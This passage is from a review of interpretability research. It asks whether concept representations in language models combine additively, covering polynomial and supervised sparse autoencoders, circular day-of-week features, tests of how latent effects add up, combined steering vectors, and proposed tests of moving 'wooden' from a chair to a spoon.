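Here z_i is the activation of latent i, A_i is its ordinary direction, and B_ij is a direction that the decoder adds only when latents i and j are both active. The weights λ₂ and λ₃ are learned. In the main example, a "star" latent and a "coffee" latent are both active on "Starbucks", and the product of their activations adds a direction that neither latent contributes alone.

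With 16,384 latents there are about 134 million pairs, far too many to learn a separate direction for each. The decoder therefore computes about 64 weighted sums of all the activations, squares each one, and builds every pair's direction from these shared components. This adds only 3% to the number of parameters for GPT-2 Small. Latents with similar weights also interact with others in similar ways, so what the decoder learns about one pair can carry over to another. In this respect, the decoder implements a version of the modification account.

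The researchers tested the method on four models with three types of SAE. They classified texts using only the most informative latent, in tasks such as identifying a text's language or the profession of a biography's subject. The method raised the average F1 score by about 8 points, with gains ranging from 12 points on GPT-2 Small to less than 1 on Gemma 2 2B. The higher scores show that individual latents became more informative, but the tasks don't test how latents represent phrases.

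The reconstruction error is more relevant to phrases, and it hardly changed. It fell in three of the twelve comparisons and rose in seven. A polynomial decoder becomes an ordinary one when λ₂ and λ₃ are zero, so it should do at least as well if training finds the best solution. If hidden states contained large interactions of this form, the product terms should reduce the error noticeably. But training may not have found the best solution, and a small interaction could still matter, as it did in CLIP.

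The researchers also argue that the product terms represent meaning rather than mere co-occurrence. The strength of a pair's interaction correlated only .06 with how often the two latents were active together, compared with .82 for the covariance of latents in an ordinary SAE. But covariance is calculated from the same activations as co-occurrence, so a high correlation is almost automatic, and arbitrary interaction weights would also have a correlation near zero. In a better test, GPT-4o-mini rated how well each interaction matched the concept that its two latents suggest, and 12% of 70,000 pairs scored above 0.9. It is hard to tell how impressive that is without ratings for randomly matched pairs. The paper's steering experiment does not test the claim, because it added only the two latents' ordinary directions and left out the product term.

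### One fixed block per concept

A researcher who already knows which concepts to look for can prevent composed latents by design. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues, 2026) uses about 1,500 prompts for the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, written from a list of concepts such as "blond hair", "blue eyes" and "on horseback". Each concept has a block of ten numbers, which are all zero when the concept is absent from a prompt and take the same learned values in every prompt that includes it. A decoder turns the blocks into the prompt's embedding, the set of vectors from which the generator makes its image.

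Because the blocks do not overlap, the reconstruction is

x̂ = Σ_k W_k σ(y_k)

where the sum runs over the concepts present, y_k is the block for concept k, σ is a simple nonlinear function, and W_k is the decoder's weights for that block. Each term depends on one concept only, so this is exactly the additive account.

The researchers left certain combinations out of training, such as blond hair with blue eyes in particular settings. They then swapped the brown-hair block with the blond-hair block. The hair colour changed correctly in all of the more than 50 generated images they inspected, although other parts sometimes changed too. They acknowledge that hair colour may be an easy case. It probably is, because the embedding keeps a separate vector for every token and has about 1.3 million numbers. The words for hair and eyes mostly affect different vectors, so their contributions can add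 up without much interaction, which makes this an easier test than a single hidden state at a noun.

### Features with more than one dimension

Each feature described so far has a single direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) argue in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that some features need a plane or a larger space. They call a two-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into two features that are independent or that never occur together.

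To find such features, they grouped SAE latents with similar directions and examined what each group represented together. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lay in order around a circle, and so did the months. An ordinary SAE tends to hide this arrangement. Two latents could span the plane of the circle, but both would be active for most days. Using one latent for each day is sparser, so the dictionary appears to have seven separate units for what is one shared feature in the model.

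The model also uses the circle. Engels and colleagues asked Mistral questions such as what day is two days from Monday, and it answered 31 of 49 correctly. In early layers, moving the hidden state to another day's place on the circle and setting everything else to its average affected the answer nearly as much as replacing the entire hidden state.

In a smaller experiment directly relevant to modifiers, they plotted Mistral's hidden states for phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". The early version of each day lay closer to the day before, and the late version closer to the day after. Because the days lie on a circle, "early" moves different days in different directions. Neighbouring days are 51 degrees apart, so Monday and Thursday are 154 degrees apart, and "early" moves them in nearly opposite directions. Adding a fixed vector cannot do this, but a rotation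 can, and a rotation is a matrix, like those Baroni and Zamparelli used for adjectives. The evidence consists of plots with no measure of effect size, and the phrases are not adjective-noun pairs, but the pattern is what the modification account predicts.

Researchers do not know how common such features are. Engels and colleagues found few other groups they could interpret, and suggest that their method may have missed some or that there may not be many.

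### A wooden spoon that is probably large

People expect wooden spoons to be large, although neither wooden things nor spoons are large in general. The repairs would represent this in different ways:

| Repair | Account it assumes | How "large" could appear |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka SAE | Additive, with room for separate units among the later latents | An active "large" latent, or a late latent for wooden spoons |
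| PolySAE | Modification | A product of "wooden" and "spoon" that points towards "large" |
| Supervised SAE | Additive | Only if someone labels the phrase "large" |
| Multi-dimensional features | Additive between features, unrestricted within one | A joint feature for the material and size of spoons |

An ordinary SAE could also represent the inference that a wooden spoon is probably large. If the hidden state already encodes this inference, a "large" latent can turn on beside "wooden" and "spoon". The reconstruction is still a sum, but the active set now includes a latent that neither word activates alone. However, much the same latents would be active for a text that explicitly mentions a large wooden spoon, and nothing in the list of active latents would connect the size to the material.

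A late Matryoshka latent for wooden spoons could make that connection. It might represent only the interaction, while the general latents represent the rest. But it would apply only to wooden spoons, so the dictionary would need another latent for wooden ladles. A joint feature for material and size would avoid this, but a correlation between the two is not enough to make the feature irreducible. If their joint distribution were Gaussian, for example, a rotation could turn them into two independent features.

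The supervised SAE cannot represent the inferred size, because its codes for a wooden and a metal spoon differ in exactly the same way as its codes for a wooden and a metal chair.

PolySAE is the only one of the four whose decoder can attribute "large" to the pair and apply what it has learned to similar pairs. But its encoder can also activate a "large" latent, which would make the product unnecessary. Researchers could test whether the decoder attributes size to the pair by comparing product directions with the ordinary direction for "large". If it does, the product for "wooden" and "spoon" should point towards "large", the product for "metal" and "spoon" towards "small", and the product for "wooden" and "chair" towards neither.

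## Steering and removal experiments: do the effects of features add up?

Researchers can test whether later layers use "blue" and "square" separately or only as a pair by changing the hidden state and measuring the model's output. Suppose removing "blue" lowers the score of an answer by 2 and removing "square" lowers it by 1. If later layers use the two separately, removing both should lower it by 3. Any other drop means the effects interact, even if the hidden state is exactly the sum of the vectors for "blue" and "square". People who explain an output by listing latents and their effects, or who steer with several directions at once, usually assume the effects add.

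### Keeping and removing latents

Ma, Mei and Sala tested this assumption in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*. For each prompt, they took the 16 SAE latents that were most active at one token, kept some and removed the rest. If S is the set of latents they kept, the edited hidden state is

h(S) = h₀ + Σ z_i d_i

where the sum runs over the latents in S, z_i is a latent's activation and d_i is its direction. Everything else in the hidden state, including whatever the SAE failed to rebuild, stays in h₀. The remaining layers then run on the edited state. The result, g(S), is a single number from the output, such as how strongly the model prefers the correct form of a verb to the wrong one.

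There are 65,536 ways to keep or remove 16 latents. The researchers sampled 384 of them for each prompt, fitted an additive formula on 256 and tested it on the other 128. The formula has a constant and one number per latent:

g(S) ≈ c + Σ w_i

Their measure, the SAE additivity residual, is the formula's mean squared error divided by the variance of g over the subsets. It is the share of the variation in the output that single-latent effects do not explain.

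Here is an example with two latents, A and B, and invented outputs:

| Latents kept | Output | Best additive prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| A | 2 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| B | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Both | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

The mean squared error is 0.25 and the variance of the outputs is 3.5, so the residual is 0.25/3.5, or 7%. The interaction is 5 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 2. This is the same calculation as the four-phrase comparison, but with outputs instead of hidden states. The residual is only 7% even though the two latents together raise the output by 5 and their separate effects add up to 3.

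If the rest of the model computed only a weighted sum of the hidden state plus a constant, the residual would be exactly zero. The researchers tested a control that did this, and its residual was zero apart from rounding error.

### How much the single effects leave unexplained

The main experiment used six tasks, with 1,000 prompts for each task and model. The table gives the median residual at one fairly late layer of each model:

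| Task | Gemma 3 4B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a repeated name | 3.7% | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| Making a verb agree with its subject | 3.7% | 2.4% | 3.1% |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 3.5% | 4.9% | 8.2% |
| Recalling a fact | 5.3% | 5.5% | 7.7% |
| Naming who received something | 4.2% | 1.5% | 4.2% |
| Comparing two numbers | 2.1% | 4.2% | 5.6% |

Single-latent effects therefore explained at least 90% of the variance in every case. The median residual was above zero in all 57 combinations of model, layer and task tested. This is expected, because the layers after the edit are nonlinear and almost any nonlinear computation would give a positive residual. The size of the residual is more informative. It was between 11% and 32% at the earliest layers tested and usually fell with depth, probably in part because fewer layers remain in which the effects could interact.

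To test whether SAE latents are better units than arbitrary ones, Ma and colleagues mixed the 16 contributions into 16 new vectors that span the same space and have the same sum. The SAE latents had a lower residual than the mixed vectors in all 18 comparisons. The gap was large for verb agreement in Mistral (0.022 against 0.120) but tiny for comparing numbers in the same model (0.065 against 0.066).

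This suggests that the latents correspond to something later layers can use separately. But the comparison may favour the latents. Removing a latent sets its strength to zero, whereas removing some of the mixed vectors can reverse a latent or make it stronger than before. By a rough calculation, removing half of the mixed vectors does this to about a third of the latents. The resulting states are less like those the model normally produces, so later layers may respond to them less regularly.

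Whether effects add up also depends on the size of the change. When the researchers removed only half of each contribution, the residual fell in eight of nine settings. Any smooth function is nearly linear over a small enough range, so effects that add up for small edits may not add up for large ones.

They then added a term to the formula for each of the 120 pairs of latents. The rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs, which measures how well the formula orders the subsets, rose from an average of 0.978 to 0.996. Using 120 randomly chosen triples instead of the pairs gave worse predictions in all 18 settings. Most of the error left after adding up single effects therefore seems to come from interactions between pairs.

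### Sixteen steering directions at once

The effects of single directions predicted their combined effect much less well when the same researchers added directions instead of removing them. They took 16 published SAE directions meant to improve Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, and tried 1,024 combinations on 1,400 questions. The additive formula left 64% of the variation in accuracy unexplained, and the rank correlation between predicted and measured accuracy was only 0.587. Including terms for pairs of directions reduced the unexplained variation to 39% and raised the correlation to 0.779, but made the ranking slightly worse in four of the test's 14 subjects.

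This residual is so much larger for several reasons. Each direction acts at a different layer, so the later ones act on states that the earlier ones have already changed. The number of directions also matters. In a smaller run, the residual was 26% for six directions and 78% for 16. Accuracy also depends on a cutoff. A push too weak to change an answer by itself may change it when combined with a second push, and this counts as an interaction even if the two pushes' effects on the answers' scores add perfectly.

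None of these experiments involved adjective-noun phrases. The 16 latents were chosen only for being the most active, so a pair could consist of two latents for grammar. A test of modified concepts would keep or remove each of two latents at the noun, one for "wooden" and one for "spoon", and measure the probability the model assigns to the object being large. The same calculation would show whether the effect on that probability comes from one latent or from the pair.

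### Directions for whole phrases

Another approach is to start with a direction for the whole phrase and test its effects. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) wanted to detect concepts such as "black hole" in a hidden state when the prompt doesn't name them. The simplest tools find only single tokens, such as "black", while those that find whole phrases either take much more preparation or can give unreliable descriptions.

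To get a direction for a phrase, the researchers insert the phrase into a fixed text, which contains an instruction to remember the concept followed by a sentence stating that Paris is the capital of France. They record the model's hidden states in the Paris sentence, subtract the average state at each position and combine the results in a weighted average. The Paris sentence is always the same, so any differences between the results must come from the phrase. A further calculation converts the direction for use at other layers.

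Gong and colleagues point out that a sum of word directions can't replace this procedure, because "black hole" and "hole black" would get the same vector. They also tested the procedure on 500 words that are normally single tokens, so the correct directions were already known. They split each word in two, for example into "air" and "port", and checked which of the 500 directions was closest to the result. The procedure found the right word 98.0–99.8% of the time in five models, compared with 23.4–66.8% for the average of the two pieces.

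So the direction for a whole word is not the average of the directions for its pieces. This is weaker evidence against the additive account of phrases than it seems, because "air" contributes little of its usual meaning to "airport", whereas "red" contributes most of its meaning to "red car". A plain average is also the simplest additive rule. The researchers did not try the general form Au + Bv, which treats the first and second words differently and so would give "black hole" and "hole black" different directions.

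They also tested whether the directions have effects. One of their prompts asks for the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, which requires getting from the description to "black hole" and from there to "event horizon". Each prompt has a partner that asks the same kind of question about a different concept. The researchers removed the first concept's direction from the hidden state, added the partner's, and checked whether the partner's answer moved into the model's ten most likely next tokens. The ranges cover 2,400 trials on each of the five models:

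| Edit | Partner's answer in top ten | Partner's answer in, original out |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one concept and add the other | 28–61% | 16–59% |
| Add only | 20–58% | 7–55% |
| Remove only | 4–5% | 1–2% |
| Add a random direction of the same size | 2–5% | 1–2% |

Later layers evidently use these directions, and about 63% of the concepts were written as two or more words. But no edit in the comparison added together the directions for the individual words. If adding the directions for "black" and "hole" had redirected the answers as well as the direction for "black hole" did, the phrase's direction would contain nothing that mattered beyond its parts.

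### Adding two steering vectors

Most studies that combine two directions use personality traits. Combining two traits is more like giving one noun two adjectives than like combining an adjective with a noun, but it lets researchers compare a joint direction directly with its parts.

Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, made that comparison. They had a language model write self-descriptions for more than 2,100 fictional characters, then scored each character on eight traits from Carl Jung's theory of personality. They use the theory only as a set of labels and acknowledge that it is poorly validated. To get a trait's direction, they had three models play the ten highest-scoring and the ten lowest-scoring characters, and subtracted the average hidden state of the second group from that of the first. For a joint direction, they ranked the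 characters by the sum of two scores and repeated the procedure. They then looked for the weights that came closest to

u₁₂ = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂

and measured the length of what was left over, with the joint direction having length 1:

| Directions used to rebuild the joint direction | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own two traits | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Unrelated traits | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.38 |

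When a random vector replaced the joint direction, the leftover was 1.00. A leftover of 0.38 is about 14% of the squared length, so the two traits account for most of the joint direction.

Zai and colleagues conclude that single directions capture only part of a joint target. The remainder may come from the choice of characters rather than from an interaction between the traits. Each direction comes from only 20 characters, and the characters that score highest on the sum of two traits are not the ones that score highest on either trait, so they will also differ in other ways. Extracting the same single direction twice from different characters would show how large a remainder to expect from sampling alone. Zai and colleagues did not test whether the fitted sum steers a model as well as the joint direction does.

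Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, made steering vectors for 19 traits, such as "sarcastic" and "optimistic", and added them to Qwen3 8B in all 171 pairs. A second model rated from 0 to 100 how strongly the responses showed each trait. A pair counted as constructive if both ratings stayed at 50 or above and neither was more than 20 points lower than with that trait's vector alone. It was destructive if both ratings fell by more than 20 points, and dominant if one trait stayed strong while the other fell. Of the pairs, 64 were constructive, 67 were dominant and 40 were destructive. All 40 destructive pairs combined two traits that the model does not show strongly without steering.

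*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) also reports problems with combining vectors. Every method it tested for applying two vectors at once reduced the expression of the traits by at least 15%, and one trait often dominated. In *PERSONA* (2026), however, adding an "inventive" vector to a "nervous" one produced both traits, along with a predictable side effect on carelessness. The paper takes this as evidence that effects add, but this result comes from a single pair, chosen because the two vectors were nearly at right angles.

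The angle matters because vectors that aren't perpendicular affect each other's traits even when their effects simply add. *ORBIT* (2026) found a cosine of −0.45 between the directions for "concise" and "expert", and 0.46 between those for "casual" and "empathetic". If both vectors in a pair have length 1, adding them moves the hidden state 1 − 0.45 = 0.55 units along each direction in the first pair and 1.46 units in the second, compared with 1 unit for each vector alone.

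The categories that Zeng and colleagues used can't distinguish effects that add up from a true interaction. Suppose a model's sarcasm rating is 40 without steering, 90 with the sarcasm vector and 10 with the optimism vector. If the effects add, the rating with both vectors is 40 + 50 − 30 = 60. This would count as interference because it is 30 points lower than with the sarcasm vector alone. Finding an interaction requires subtracting both single effects from the combined effect, as Ma and colleagues did with latents. Zeng and colleagues also added every vector at full strength and didn't test a random vector of the same size as a control, so some of the losses may come from pushing the hidden state too far.

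### Predicting failures from the angles between concepts

If overlapping directions disturb each other, it should be possible to predict which combinations a model will get wrong before testing any of them. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, tried this. Their measure of interference takes the absolute cosines between the vectors involved, adds them up for each vector, divides by the number of vectors and keeps the largest result. For two concepts it is

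|cos(a₁, a₂)| / 2

which is 0 for vectors at right angles and 0.5 for parallel ones.

One of their tests used two-step questions, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*. They took one vector from a prompt asking for the author of *1984* and another from a prompt asking for George Orwell's birth year. They included only questions for which the model answered both parts correctly, so that any error came from the combination. For Llama 3.2 3B, they grouped the questions by interference and found a correlation of −.855 between a group's interference and its accuracy. The correlation over single questions must be weaker, because averaging within groups removes much of the noise, but interference still identified failures better than the overall error rate did.

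The measure also predicted errors on facts asked in other languages, using one vector for the fact in English and a set of directions for the language. The exception was Chinese in Qwen2.5 14B. Lu and colleagues suggest that this model may represent such facts directly in Chinese, so there is nothing to combine. Interference also predicted errors in small models trained on artificial commands such as "jump twice", and neither the length of the commands nor how often their words occurred together explained this.

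These results fit a model that stores two concepts as a sum and sometimes fails to separate them. The evidence is correlational, since nobody changed the angles to see whether accuracy changed. Lu and colleagues mention "black cat" as an example of combining known concepts, but they did not test adjectives and nouns. If the same holds for phrases, a model should make more mistakes about an adjective and a noun whose vectors lie close together. A measure based only on the two separate vectors would still not show which properties of the noun change, such as the size of a spoon when it is described as wooden.

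### Moving "red" from a car to an apple

The most direct test of the additive account would transfer an adjective's effect from one noun to another:

h(red car) − h(car) + h(apple)

On the additive account, adding the feature for "red" to the hidden state for "apple" gives the hidden state for "red apple". Researchers could test this by putting the sum into a prompt that mentions only an apple. If the account is right, the model should treat the apple as red and give it the same typicality rating as a red apple described in words. It should also change its predictions about correlated properties, perhaps predicting a sweeter apple, even though redness does not suggest sweetness in other things, such as cars.

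"Red" is a poor choice in practice, because a model probably expects an apple to be red anyway. The difference between "red car" and "car" also includes the effect of having any adjective there. Materials avoid both problems and have a known correlated property, because people expect wooden spoons to be large:

h(wooden chair) − h(metal chair) + h(metal spoon)

The difference between this vector and h(wooden spoon) is the interaction from the four-phrase comparison, so the transfer test shows whether that interaction affects later layers. If the model predicts that the spoon is wooden but still small, the real state for "wooden spoon" contains something that the fixed offset lacks. If it predicts a large spoon, a later layer may have inferred the size from the two parts.

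The experiment also needs an upper limit for comparison. In ordinary text, the model can also use the word "wooden" itself when processing later tokens. That word is missing from this prompt, so even a perfect state at the noun might not have the full effect. Inserting the real state for "wooden spoon" into the same prompt would show how much effect is possible.

A search found no study that has done this with adjective-noun phrases in a language model. The closest work is on image generators that use CLIP's text model to turn a prompt into one vector per token. In *Magnet*, Zhuang, Hu and Gao (2024) tried to stop Stable Diffusion from mixing up colours in prompts such as "a red chair and a blue cup". For each object, they found five similar objects, averaged the change that adding the colour made to those nouns' vectors, and added this average to the target noun's vector. They also subtracted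 similar vectors for the colours of the other objects. The share of objects with the right colour rose from 59.1% to 74.0%.

A colour offset derived from some nouns therefore helps with others, as the additive account predicts. But the prompt already included the target's colour, so the offset only strengthened it. Zhuang and colleagues also made the offset stronger for combinations that CLIP represented less reliably, such as "blue banana". When they compared 60 objects in seven colours, how far a colour moved the noun's vector depended on the noun, whereas a fixed offset would move every noun by the same distance. The change was similar for chairs of any colour, but "black" and "white" had quite different effects on "sheep", and "blue apple" stood out from apples of other colours.

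*Continuous, Subject-Specific Attribute Control in T2I Models by Identifying Semantic Directions* (2024) comes closer to a pure transfer. It takes the difference in the noun's encoding between pairs of prompts such as "an old person" and "a young person", averages it over many pairs and adds it to a noun in a prompt that doesn't mention age. The generated person then looks older or younger, depending on the strength of the offset. Some offsets also had unintended effects. For example, offsets for a vehicle's price could alter which way a car faced or how big a bike was. A change in size might be right for one noun and wrong for another, but the study did not compare the images with what people expect of the phrase. In a related experiment, edits learned for "woman" from a single picture, such as changes to make-up and hair, had similar effects on "man".

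For language models, the closest evidence is about relations between words. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) tested whether "Athens" minus "Greece" plus "China" gives a vector closest to "Beijing". This worked much better in the part of the hidden state that certain attention heads read than in the whole state. Transferring "wooden" could therefore fail in the full hidden state because of information about spelling or position, even if the meanings add. Researchers would need to test both the full state and that part of it, then ask the model about the spoon's material, its size and how typical it is of wooden spoons.
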